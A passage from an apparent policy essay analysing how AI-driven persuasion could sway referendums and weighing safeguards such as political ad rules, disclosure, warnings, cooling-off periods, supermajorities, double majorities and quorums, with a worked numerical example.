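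Those figures are measurements, but Meta's public archive does not distinguish removed advertisements from expired ones, so some of the 96% may be ordinary renewals. The researchers' broader charge that the platforms' enforcement is structurally deficient is an interpretation. The counts also do not show whether the videos changed any votes. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same evasion in Ireland as in Hungary, and reported that Meta rejects such advertisements once it learns of them.

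Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of online advertising probably helped the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in a state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The group campaigns for transparency in political advertising, and its argument is mostly advocacy, but it has measured the parties' spending. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, political actors spent about €14 million on online advertising. The AfD spent 2.75% of that, or roughly €385,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the two largest mainstream parties each spent about five times as much.

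The AfD's rivals therefore lost more advertising than it did. But this lost them votes only if the advertising had been winning them votes, and the group does not estimate whether it had. A better test would compare the AfD's gains in districts where its rivals used to advertise heavily with its gains elsewhere.

The pattern also differs between countries. Estonia's nationalist Conservative People's Party spent about €75,000 on Meta ads in the last month before the 2023 election, more than the Reform Party or the Social Democrats, according to figures a rival party's secretary-general cited in Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026). The same withdrawal might therefore have hurt the nationalists most in Estonia. Estonian parties now rely more on unpaid posts, including one politician's gardening and cooking videos.

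In October 2026, the European Commission opened a pilot version of a public archive that will hold the notices for online political advertisements. Use is voluntary for now (The Brussels Times, *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, 2026). With Google and Meta out of the market, the archive will contain much less than its designers presumably expected. The next month, a commissioner met advertisers and other interested parties to review the law's first year and discuss how to make compliance easier (European Commission, *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026).

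### How much tailoring adds

Meta cited the limits on targeting as its main example of an unworkable rule. Those limits would matter most if tailored text were much more persuasive than good generic text, and the largest experiments suggest it is not. In the UK study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations by giving the model the participant's opinion and reasons, by training it on conversations together with personal details such as age and party, or by using those details to pick the most promising reply. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points of agreement (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), far less than the gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence.

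The best-known result on the other side is weaker than people often assume. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, which in some debates knew personal details such as their age. When the AI and the humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is where the study's figure of 81.2% higher odds comes from:

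$$\frac{0.644}{0.356} \approx 1.81.$$

That figure compares a personalised AI with human debaters, so it combines the effect of using AI with the effect of personalising it. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal details isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that this difference was not statistically significant after they fixed a calculation error. The estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited 81.2% as the gain from personalisation.

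Other studies do find that personalising messages helps. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality or ideology seemed more persuasive to them and made them more willing to pay or donate. That research covered consumer marketing and health as well as politics. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also stresses that how persuasive a message seems is a different measure from how much it changes an opinion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers personalise messages with different information, from someone's age to their existing opinion.

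Data collected about a voter beforehand may also be less useful in a conversation, since a chatbot can ask her what worries her. If so, the "generic" chatbots in these experiments were already adapting to each person, and the data could add little.

### What the law leaves out

If a ban on tailored text removed 0.43 of the 10 points in the running example, the yes vote would fall from 51% to 50.8% and the proposal would still pass. For this part of targeting, the law does restrict the less important means of influence.

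The experiments assigned people at random, so they could not measure the effect of choosing the audience. Suppose a message moves a persuadable quarter of the electorate by 10 points and everyone else by 2. A campaign that can reach 20% of voters raises the yes share by 0.8 points if it picks them at random, but by 2 points if its data correctly identifies persuadable voters. Audience selection also lets campaigns hide inconsistent promises from people who would object. These two effects of audience selection are better reasons for the EU's limits than the persuasive power of tailored text.

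The larger gap is that the European Union's transparency rules do not cover unpaid posts, or private messages and phone calls that involve no advertising service. They also exclude an organisation's in-house work, although the targeting rules still apply to it. A party that built its own chatbot might therefore need consent to use voters' data, but the regulation would not require it to label the conversation.

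*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* takes the simpler view that the regulation does not cover chatbots at all. A general-purpose assistant that answers a question about the referendum is even less like a paid advertisement. If its developer had instructed it to favour a yes vote, a regulator might treat that as in-house campaigning, but would first have to discover the instruction.

Unpaid accounts are hard to police even where other rules apply. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, platforms acted on 13 of 85 posts that researchers flagged as electoral disinformation, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026). The researchers' flags were not legal rulings, so some of the other 72 posts may not have broken any rule.

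### Slower and shorter conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Their AI persuader was about 4 points less persuasive when they limited it to human length and speed, so a law could impose similar limits on campaign chatbots, such as 50 words per reply and one reply every 90 seconds. An inspector could check compliance by chatting with the system.

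The experiment implies a reduction of about 30%, which would cut the campaign's effect in the running example from 10 points to 7 and the yes vote to 49.5%. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear whether a word limit alone would do as much. A word limit would annoy voters less than waiting a minute and a half for each answer.

Campaigns could evade a word limit on each reply by sending several messages in a row, so the law would need a limit per conversation or per day. That limit would not restrict how many conversations a system could hold at once, and it would cut some useful answers short. For example, someone who asks how the agencies would handle an appeal over her disability benefit may need an answer longer than 50 words. As in an AI debate, the chatbot could link to a longer answer, as long as everyone who asks gets the same one and opponents can read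 it.

### Disclosing the purpose of a conversation

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the experiment on 1,500 UK adults, run just before the rule took effect, labelling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference to how much it persuaded people. Agreement with the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to AI, so the label added almost no information.

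Disclosing the campaign's purpose worked much better. When the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cannot separate the effect of learning the aim from that of learning that the chatbot was told to hide it. A campaign that didn't order concealment might face less resistance. A dishonest campaign could also disclose false instructions, so an auditor would need access to the real ones.

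Warnings do not depend on the campaign's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short notice shown to some participants before a political conversation with an AI. The notice warned that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade people and that the answers may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced attitude change by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The pooled reduction in points was about 2 on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

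The percentage may understate how well the warning worked. The AI usually argued against whatever the participant had said at the start, and people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again. Some of the change in the unwarned group may therefore not have come from persuasion, in which case the warning removed more than half of the AI's real persuasive effect. But participants read the warning immediately before the conversation. A leaflet that arrived three weeks earlier would probably do less, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

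Applied proportionally to the running example, these results would give the following outcomes if every voter the campaign reached were covered.

| Rule | Remaining effect (points) | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 51% |
| No tailored text | 9.6 | 50.8% |
| Limits on length and speed | 7 | 49.5% |
| General warning | 5.2 | 48.6% |
| Disclosure of purpose | 5 | 48.5% |

Full coverage is unlikely. If disclosure halves the effect among a share $c$ of the voters whom the campaign reaches, the yes vote is

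$$46 + 0.5 \times 10 \times (1 - 0.5c).$$

The proposal loses its majority only when $c$ is at least 40%. For the limits on length and speed, the threshold is about 67%. A campaign that worked mainly through unlabelled accounts would keep $c$ below both thresholds. Warnings have an advantage against such a campaign because an electoral authority could publish them without knowing who runs the accounts, and the developers of popular assistants could show them whenever someone asks about the referendum.

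Disclosure and warnings can also cause a false rejection. Suppose the yes campaign's chatbot gave accurate, balanced answers, and the rise to 51% reflected what voters thought after considering them. Making those voters twice as resistant would defeat a proposal they had good reasons to support. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not test whether warned people could tell good arguments from bad ones. At a minimum, both campaigns' chatbots should carry the same notice, so that the notice doesn't protect just one side.

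### Free speech and small campaigns

Political speech has strong legal protection because people in power have an interest in restricting it. The European Union's regulation exempts personal opinions and unpaid editorial content, and states that any limit on expression must be necessary and proportionate. The evidence on tailoring makes it hard to argue that a ban on tailored text is necessary to prevent undue persuasion. Protecting people's data and exposing hidden promises are stronger justifications. Disclosure is easier to defend than a ban because the campaign can still say what it likes, although it must also carry a message that hurts it.

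The regulation defines political advertising so broadly that a charity that pays to promote a post about a bill on domestic violence may count as a political advertiser. The Wikipedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* reports warnings that this could discourage speech on domestic violence and abortion. Meta's withdrawal goes further, since it covers advertising on social issues as well as elections. In the running example, ministers could still hold press conferences, but a disability charity could no longer buy a Facebook advertisement explaining what the agencies would mean for claimants. A rule meant to prevent manipulated approval would then make it harder for some of the people best placed to expose manipulation to reach the public.

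Paperwork also burdens the smallest advertisers most. *Transparency rules around political advertising in Ireland* (WorldbyStorm, 2026), a blog post quoting the Irish Independent, says that any newspaper notice or poster from a politician must now state its cost and who requested it. It must also carry a QR code linking to a page with the sponsor's contact details, the source of the money and how the price was calculated. If preparing that page costs €40 in staff time, it nearly doubles the cost of a €50 notice in a parish newsletter but adds less than 0.1% to a €50,000 campaign. The regulation relaxes some record-keeping for very small publishers, but they still have to provide the label and the notice.

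An exemption for small spenders would help, provided it was based on a sponsor's total spending. If it was based on the cost of each advertisement, a large campaign could use AI to produce a thousand different €50 advertisements and label none of them.

Governments could also give opponents a right to reply to political advertisements instead of restricting the advertisements. Who Targets Me's *A right of reply for digital ads* (2026) proposes letting opponents attach a prominent response to any political advertisement about them or their contest. In a referendum, each campaign's reply would appear under every advertisement from the other side. The reply would reach the same people as the advertisement, so advertisers could no longer keep objections from their audience by excluding critics from it. The group calls the idea speculative, and it could work only on platforms that still sell political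 advertising, which Google and Meta no longer do in the EU.

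## Cooling-off periods

Rules on campaign messages limit how far a campaign can move voters. Persuasion tends to wear off, so a cooling-off period can reduce the effect that remains. If a majority exists only because of a recent burst of messages, the same people may vote differently a few weeks later.

### Where the delay can go

A minimum interval between the proposal and the vote gives opponents time to organise and journalists time to check claims. A silence period stops campaigning shortly before people vote. A delay before the result takes effect gives courts time to hear challenges. The length of these periods varies widely under existing rules.

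| Type of delay | Where it applies | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Interval before the vote | Australia, constitutional amendments | Two to six months after parliament passes the proposal |
| Interval before the vote | Ireland, referendums | 30 to 90 days after the order that sets the date |
| Interval before the vote | Denmark, referendums on ordinary bills | 12 to 18 weekdays after the official notice |
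| Silence period | Spain | The day before the vote |
| Silence period | India | The 48 hours before polls close |
| Silence period | Australia, television and radio advertisements only | From the end of Wednesday until polls close on Saturday |
| Wait after the vote | Oregon, citizen-initiated laws | 30 days |
| Wait after the vote | Ireland, referendums | At least seven days, for legal challenges |

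The silence periods last one to three days, so they can help only if persuasion fades very quickly.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Field studies from before conversational AI found that the effects of advertising were short-lived. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly assigned when and how heavily one campaign advertised on television in different areas. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect faded rapidly. A 2018 review of field experiments on American campaigns by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that contacting voters long before a general election could persuade them, but that the effect had decayed by election day. The effects of a conversation can last longer. In an earlier study in Miami, Kalla and Broockman found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation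 reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

AI conversations fall between these cases. In their 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The effect of short written messages lasted slightly better. According to the study's supplement, reading a 200-word text moved opinion by 6.1 points at first and 3.0 points a month later, while a conversation on the same issues moved it by 8.8 points and then 3.2. The advantage of conversation had almost disappeared, so a campaign facing a month's delay might do as well with short written messages.

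The evidence from elections is weaker. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recontacted their American participants more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump. They compared each person's change of opinion then with the change right after the chat, and estimated that 34% of the shift in candidate preference remained. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%. A direct comparison of the people who had talked to each chatbot gave 26%, but the sample was too small to rule out zero.

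The effect on voting intentions may last longer than the effect on opinions, but the evidence conflicts and comes from comparisons that Lin and colleagues had not planned in advance. Immediately after the chats, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. At the follow-up, that gap was still 3.0 points, but the corresponding gap in intentions to vote for Trump had vanished.

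Vargiu and Nai argue that AI's effects should not be dismissed as volatile, because a third of the shift lasted. This is reasonable, since a third of a large shift can decide a close vote. But the two thirds that faded matter just as much for a cooling-off period.

Changes in feelings about political opponents seem to fade sooner than changes in opinions about policy. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had Democrats spend five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the resulting warmth towards Republicans had gone within a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found no lasting effect on feelings towards the two parties, but participants' positions on issues stayed closer together after one type of conversation, in which the AI played an opponent who agreed with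 them. A short delay may therefore protect better against a surge of anger or goodwill than against a changed opinion about a policy.

### A month's delay in the running example

The campaign for AI-run agencies raised the yes share by 5 points overall, from 46% to 51%. Suppose the campaign then stops, the vote takes place a month later, and 40% of the shift survives. The result is

$$46 + 0.4 \times 5 = 48\%,$$

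and the proposal fails. This assumes that votes fade at the same rate as average agreement and that nothing else changes opinion in the meantime.

The majority is so thin that a shorter delay would also remove it. If the effect fades at a steady rate, the shift drops to 4 points in about a week, and the vote ties. A two-day silence period would leave a shift of 4.7 points, and the proposal would still pass with 50.7%. If most of the fading happens in the first few days, as may be true of advertising, two days would reduce the shift further. The follow-ups took place a month later, so they cannot show how quickly the effect fades in those first days.

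The delay also has to come before people act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to sign straight after the conversation. A signature or a postal vote still counts even if the effect of the persuasion later fades. If a third of voters post their ballots before a silence period begins, the silence period cannot protect them, and a campaign would have reason to encourage its new supporters to vote early.

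### A campaign that continues through the delay

A longer interval also gives the campaign more time to persuade people. Suppose it repeats its messages every month, each round moves the yes share by another 5 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next round. The shift is 5 points after the first round, 7 after the second and 7.8 after the third. It approaches

$$5 + 5(0.4) + 5(0.4)^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.4} \approx 8.3 \text{ points},$$

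which would give the proposal 54.3%. The delay would then have helped the manipulator.

The true limit could be higher, because persuasion does not seem to fade at a constant rate. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If only 40% had survived each month, almost none would have been left by then. The participants and models differed from those in the 2025 experiments, but the two results together suggest that part of the effect fades quickly and part hardly fades.

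The table shows how much this matters. Its last row assumes that 15% of each round's effect is permanent and that the rest fades, leaving 40% of the total effect after a month.

| Campaign | Vote straight after the last round | Vote one month after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 51% | 48% |
| Six monthly rounds, steady fading | 54.3% | 49.3% |
| Six monthly rounds, 15% permanent | 56.5% | 52.3% |

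If the effects of campaigning fade steadily, the proposal fails after a month without campaigning, even if the campaign ran for six months. If part of each effect is permanent, the proposal still passes.

All the figures for repeated rounds assume that the effects add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the questions that still need testing. The fifth conversation about faster benefit payments may achieve little with someone who has already accepted the argument. If each round merely restored the original 5 points, the yes share would return to 51% every month and delay would only make the campaign more expensive. But repetition makes a claim seem more accurate, even to people who know the subject well. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the data needed to test whether the effects add up, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves.

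A campaign that knows the date of the vote can save its money for messages in the final week, so it does not need their effects to accumulate. A minimum interval does not give the effects of those messages time to fade, because the interval ends when the vote begins.

### Limits and replies during the interval

If effects do add up, delay protects the vote only when something else weakens the campaign. In the model with steady fading, a campaign that moves opinion by $d$ points each month eventually shifts it by $d/0.6$ points. The yes share stays below 50% only if that shift is under 4 points, so $d$ must be under 2.4. Limits on the campaign, or replies to it, would therefore have to remove more than half of its monthly effect.

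Disclosing a chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect in the experiment on transparency cards. If a disclosure rule covered every conversation, $d$ would be 2.5 and the yes share would approach 50.2%, still a majority. Adding a week-long ban on campaigning would lower it to 49.4%, but such a ban is a serious restriction, and the people running unlabelled accounts would probably ignore it.

An organised reply restricts less speech. The electoral authority could publish the campaigns' main factual claims halfway through the interval, give each side a week to answer, and send the exchange to every household shortly before the vote, when it would influence voters most. In the running example, the no campaign might use its reply to explain how hard it would be to withdraw the standing power.

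Simply denying a false claim is unlikely to be enough. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people need another explanation to replace it. If the yes campaign blames late benefit payments on parliamentary debate, for example, the reply should deny this and give the actual cause, such as a shortage of staff.

AI could help voters check claims during a cooling-off period, but it may not make them better at checking claims alone. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21%. But when they judged new items without help, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, and the later items may have been harder. Even so, the decline is a reason to repeat corrections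 throughout the campaign instead of expecting one early lesson to protect people until the vote.

Silence periods can obstruct replies, as happened with the fake recording in Slovakia. A silence rule should therefore exempt corrections from the electoral authority and let the target of a new accusation answer it. Popular AI assistants will keep answering questions after the official campaigns stop. For those two or three days, AI developers could have their assistants direct users who ask about the referendum to the official exchange.

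### Waiting after the vote

A cooling-off period between the vote and the result taking effect cannot change any ballots. Even if support falls from 51% to 48% during that period, the recorded result is still 51%. The delay is useful only if someone can act on what is learned during it, such as a court that can annul the result or a government that must hold a second vote.

Ireland's 2012 referendum on children's rights shows how a delay before a result takes effect can give judges time to examine the government's conduct. Two days before the November vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had spent public money on information that was not impartial. The amendment passed with 58% of the vote, and a voter challenged the result. It did not become law until April 2015, after the courts had rejected her challenge. Even with the delay, she had to show that the government's conduct had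 materially affected the outcome.

This would be harder after an AI campaign, because the evidence may consist of millions of private conversations. The rules would have to make campaigns preserve records of those conversations from the start, or the wait might end before anyone obtained them. The government should not be able to use the new power during the wait. If the AI-run agencies began work the day after the vote, a court that annulled the result months later would have to undo thousands of benefit decisions.

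### What delay costs

Delay also weakens honest persuasion. If the yes campaign had raised support to 51% with accurate arguments, support would still fall to 48% after a month, and the proposal's failure would be a false rejection. The follow-ups measured how much of the total effect survived, so they do not show whether false claims fade faster than true ones. Even the balanced discussion at the Dallas deliberative poll had mostly temporary effects on policy views. A reply helps to distinguish honest persuasion from deception, because a sound argument should survive it better than a forgery.

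Another objection is that delay favours whoever can pay for the longest campaign. In the model with steady fading, each round costs the same, but the gain falls from 5 points to 2 and then to 0.8. That discourages a campaign with a fixed budget, but not a government that can use its own staff and press offices indefinitely. A disability charity may be able to afford six weeks of campaigning but not six months. A limit on total spending over the whole interval would help, provided it counted the government's own promotion of the proposal.

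The government should not control the date either. If ministers can choose any day within a long window, they can wait for a favourable month or call the vote just as their opponents run out of money. Ireland's window of 30 to 90 days gives ministers fewer days to choose from than Australia's two to six months, but its shorter minimum also gives opponents less time to prepare.

Some decisions cannot wait for months. Denmark's constitution allows an urgent bill to take effect before a referendum, but the law lapses if voters reject it. A similar rule could let AI systems process emergency payments after a flood while the public considered whether to make the power permanent. The temporary power should expire automatically unless parliament votes to renew it. Otherwise the government could create agencies to use the power, make people dependent on them, and then campaign on the disruption a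 no vote would cause.

Cooling-off periods protect people least when manipulation changes their beliefs for longer than the delay. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient or a stricter view without revealing its aim. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The chatbot always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that this drift did not explain the result.

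The study was small and did not concern politics, but a campaign could make similar arguments about whether it is wrong to stop someone's benefit without a human decision. A two-week wait would not undo the resulting change of opinion. If the new opinion lasted, that would not show whether the person had been manipulated, because people also keep opinions they have good reasons to hold.

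## Supermajorities, double majorities and repeated votes

A manipulated belief that outlasts a cooling-off period will still influence the vote. Many constitutions therefore require more than a single bare majority for important changes. Officials can apply such a rule without knowing why anyone voted yes, which helps when the evidence of manipulation is hidden in private conversations with chatbots. For the same reason, the rule can block an honest majority as easily as a manipulated one.

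### Higher thresholds

Suppose support starts at $s$ and a campaign reaches a share $c$ of voters. To pass a threshold $T$, it must shift the voters it reaches by

$$\frac{T-s}{c}.$$

In the running example, support for the AI-run agencies starts at 46% and the campaign reaches half the voters.

| Required yes share | Shift across the whole electorate (points) | Shift among the half reached (points) |
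|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | just over 4 | just over 8 |
| 55% | 9 | 18 |
| 60% | 14 | 28 |
| Two thirds | 20.7 | 41.3 |

The campaign's 10-point shift among the voters it reaches is enough for a simple majority but falls far short of 60%. Even a much stronger campaign might fail. In the contests with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If a campaign did as well with half of all opponents and lost no existing supporters, the yes share would be

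$$46 + 0.5 \times 54 \times 0.48 = 59\%.$$

Designers can choose a threshold by estimating the most that manipulation could add to a proposal's share of the vote. If that is 5 points, any proposal that gets more than 55% would have had a majority without manipulation. A 60% rule allows for up to 10 points. Designers would need to revise the estimate regularly because AI persuaders have been improving.

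A 60% threshold also defeats honest proposals that have 50 to 60% support. *Counting the Many*, by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, describes such a case from British Columbia. A citizens' assembly of 160 people spent six weekends learning about electoral systems and six more deliberating, then proposed a new voting system for the province. The government required 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. In May 2005 the proposal won in 77 of 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the vote. This may well have been a false rejection, although nobody measured how carefully the wider public had considered the proposal.

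A threshold can also change what a government proposes. According to *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014), most research on voting by people with different information had treated the proposal as fixed. That research found majority rule better than unanimity, because a large electorate voting by majority combines its information efficiently, while unanimity always leads to some mistakes. But a government that needs 60% may have to offer better terms. In the running example, it might let parliament withdraw the agencies' power at any time, a concession it could skip if a chatbot campaign could win it 51%. It might also add an unrelated increase in benefits, so a higher threshold does not guarantee a better proposal.

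### What the 64% result shows

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives a theoretical reason for a 64% threshold. It studies proposals with several parts, where majority voting can produce cycles. Majorities may prefer package B to A, C to B, and A to C, so whoever sets the order of the votes can influence the outcome.

Imagine a map with one axis for the speed of benefit decisions and another for the amount of human control. Each voter has an ideal point on the map and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. When a rival proposal competes with the average voter's ideal, a straight line halfway between the two separates their supporters. If voters are spread out smoothly, without separate clusters, at least $1/e$ of them, or 36.8%, are always on the average voter's side of the line. The rival can therefore win at most

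$$1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63.2\%,$$

which is not enough under a 64% rule.

The result is relevant to William Riker's argument about voting orders because, if the law already matched the average voter's ideal, a government could not use a series of votes to move it away step by step. But the result does not show that 64% is the right threshold for a single yes-or-no referendum, where no cycle can occur. It also takes voters' opinions as given, so if an AI campaign changed those opinions and thereby moved the average, a 64% rule would protect the manipulated average. Voters might also form two separate camps over AI-run agencies, which would violate the assumption that opinions are spread smoothly.

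### Double majorities

Under a double majority, a manipulator has to win in enough places as well as win enough votes. Article 142 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* requires some proposals, including constitutional amendments, to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Six cantons have half a vote each, which makes 23 cantonal votes, so a proposal needs at least 12. The rule dates from 1848. The historian Olivier Meuwly told Le Regard Libre that it was a compromise by the victors of the previous year's civil war, the Sonderbund War, who wanted to bring the Catholic cantons into the new state.

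In November 2020 a proposal on the responsibilities of Swiss businesses won 50.7% of the vote but only 8.5 cantonal votes, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *popular votes*. Four months later, a ban on full facial coverings won 51.2% and 18 cantonal votes. National support was almost the same, so the difference in cantonal votes came from where each proposal's supporters lived.

Such rejections are rare. Swissinfo reported that the cantons had overruled a popular majority on only two citizen-initiated proposals since 1891, the other in 1955. The cantons have also blocked amendments from parliament, including a family policy measure that won more than 54% of the vote in March 2013, according to Swissinfo's *Reconciling majority and minority interests*.

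Australia requires a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of its six states. Kampmark (2023) notes in *The Voice outcome, predictable from the start, shows the hurdle* that eight of the 44 proposals put to voters before the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body passed. The 2023 proposal also failed, with about 60% voting no. According to an opinion article in The Spectator Australia, only five of the 36 earlier defeats were due to the state requirement alone. Three of those five had won at most 50.64% of the national vote, but another, a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses at the same time, had won 62.2%. The state requirement has therefore stopped some very thin majorities of the kind a manipulator might produce, but it has also stopped a large one.

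The next table shows how much it can matter where a campaign gains votes. In this invented country, two campaigns each raise the national yes share from 46% to 51%. One raises it by 5 points in every region, while the other raises it by 12.5 points in region A and leaves the other regions unchanged.

| Region | Share of voters | Yes before | After an even shift | After a concentrated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
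| A | 40% | 46% | 51% | 58.5% |
| B | 20% | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| C | 15% | 46% | 51% | 46% |
| D | 15% | 46% | 51% | 46% |
| E | 10% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Whole country | 100% | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Regions won | | | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With the shift spread evenly across regions, the measure passes both the popular and the regional count, while with the concentrated shift it passes only the popular one. A double majority therefore protects best against local manipulation, such as pressure from one region's dominant employer. An AI campaign on national platforms can reach every region at once. If it does, the regional count adds protection only where support in some regions starts well below the average.

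The rule also makes blocking easier. Suppose 53% of voters in every region support a proposal after honest deliberation. Under a simple majority, opponents would have to shift the national vote by 3 points to force a tie. Under the double majority, they could shift only C, D and E by 3 points to force ties there, which would move the national vote by just 1.2 points. The proposal would win 51.8% of the national vote but only two regions.

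Small regions are the obvious targets under a double majority because each vote there carries more weight. Swissinfo's *The cantonal majority principle* gives an older estimate that one vote in Appenzell Inner Rhodes had the weight of 31 in Zurich. Monitors of AI campaigns should look for unusual activity in small regions as well as nationally.

### Turnout quorums

A turnout quorum makes a result valid only if enough people vote, and an approval quorum requires yes votes from a certain share of the whole electorate. Both are meant to stop a small, motivated group from deciding for everyone, but they can reward campaigns that keep people from voting.

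Suppose out of every 100 eligible voters, 32 intend to vote yes, 23 intend to vote no and 45 don't plan to vote. Without a quorum, opponents would have to convert five yes voters to win 28 to 27. With a turnout quorum of 50%, they need only persuade six people on their own side to stay at home. Turnout then falls to 49% and the result is invalid, even though yes leads 32 to 17.

An approval quorum removes the reason for that boycott. If the proposal needs yes votes from 30% of the electorate, opponents can't block it by staying at home, because that doesn't reduce the number of yes votes. But they can now defeat it by persuading three of its supporters not to vote, perhaps by telling them that victory is certain. The proposal then fails despite leading by 29 to 23, because 29 yes votes are too few to meet the quorum.

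AI makes both tactics more practical, because a chatbot can give each person a different reason to stay at home. The petition experiments suggest that AI can get people to act on views they already hold, but did not test whether it can persuade people not to act. Switzerland has no turnout quorum for these votes. Only 47% of voters took part in the 2020 business vote, so a 50% quorum would have invalidated the result.

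Neither quorum stops a manipulator who persuades opponents of the AI-run agencies to stay at home. With 46% of electors in favour and 70% of each side voting, as in the earlier turnout example, yes loses by 32.2 votes to 37.8 per 100 electors. If the manipulator persuades six of the opponents who would have voted (a little under one in six) to stay at home, yes wins by 32.2 to 31.8. The result meets both the 50% turnout quorum and the 30% approval quorum.

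A stricter rule requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote, not just of those who do. Adrian Vermeule's *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005) treats this choice as separate from the size of the majority. Keeping opponents at home gains nothing under such a rule, because an absent voter has the same effect as a no. But if 70% of the electorate votes, a proposal needs about 71% of the votes cast.

Even when a rule requires both a supermajority of those voting and a majority of all members, a motion can pass because opponents stay away. From January 2027, the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, will need three quarters of those voting and more than half of all its members to dismiss a parliamentary ombudsman, as Karpmyr (2026) reported in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*. Suppose 180 of its 349 members favour dismissal and 169 oppose it. The motion fails if everyone votes. If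 109 opponents stay away, the 180 become exactly three quarters of those voting and the motion passes. In a referendum under a similar rule, once more than half the electorate was voting yes, keeping opponents at home would still help the yes side.

### Two votes instead of one

A second vote forces a manipulator to win again after voters have had time to learn more. To amend one of Sweden's four fundamental laws, the Riksdag must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the interval allows time to reflect and consider the consequences.

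How much a second vote helps depends on whether the two outcomes tend to go together. If a manipulator wins each vote with probability $p$, and the outcomes have correlation $r$, the probability of winning both is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The two votes are independent when $r=0$ and always have the same result when $r=1$. The table compares a manipulated proposal, which has a 60% chance of winning each vote, with an honest one, which has an 80% chance.

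| Proposal | Wins one vote | Wins both, $r=0$ | Wins both, $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 60% | 36% | 55% |
| Honest | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The outcomes of two votes are likely to be highly correlated if the same voters hear the same campaign twice. With a correlation of $r=0.8$, a manipulator who has won once has a 92% chance of winning again. Making the second outcome less predictable would reduce that chance, but honest proposals would also fail more often.

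What separates the two is an event that hurts only the manipulated proposal. Fading persuasion does not do this reliably, since honest arguments fade too. Exposure is more selective. Suppose an investigation between the votes reveals forged recordings and cuts the manipulator's chance of winning the second vote from 92% to 30%. The chance of winning both falls to

$$0.6 \times 0.3 = 18\%,$$

while the honest proposal's chance stays at 77%.

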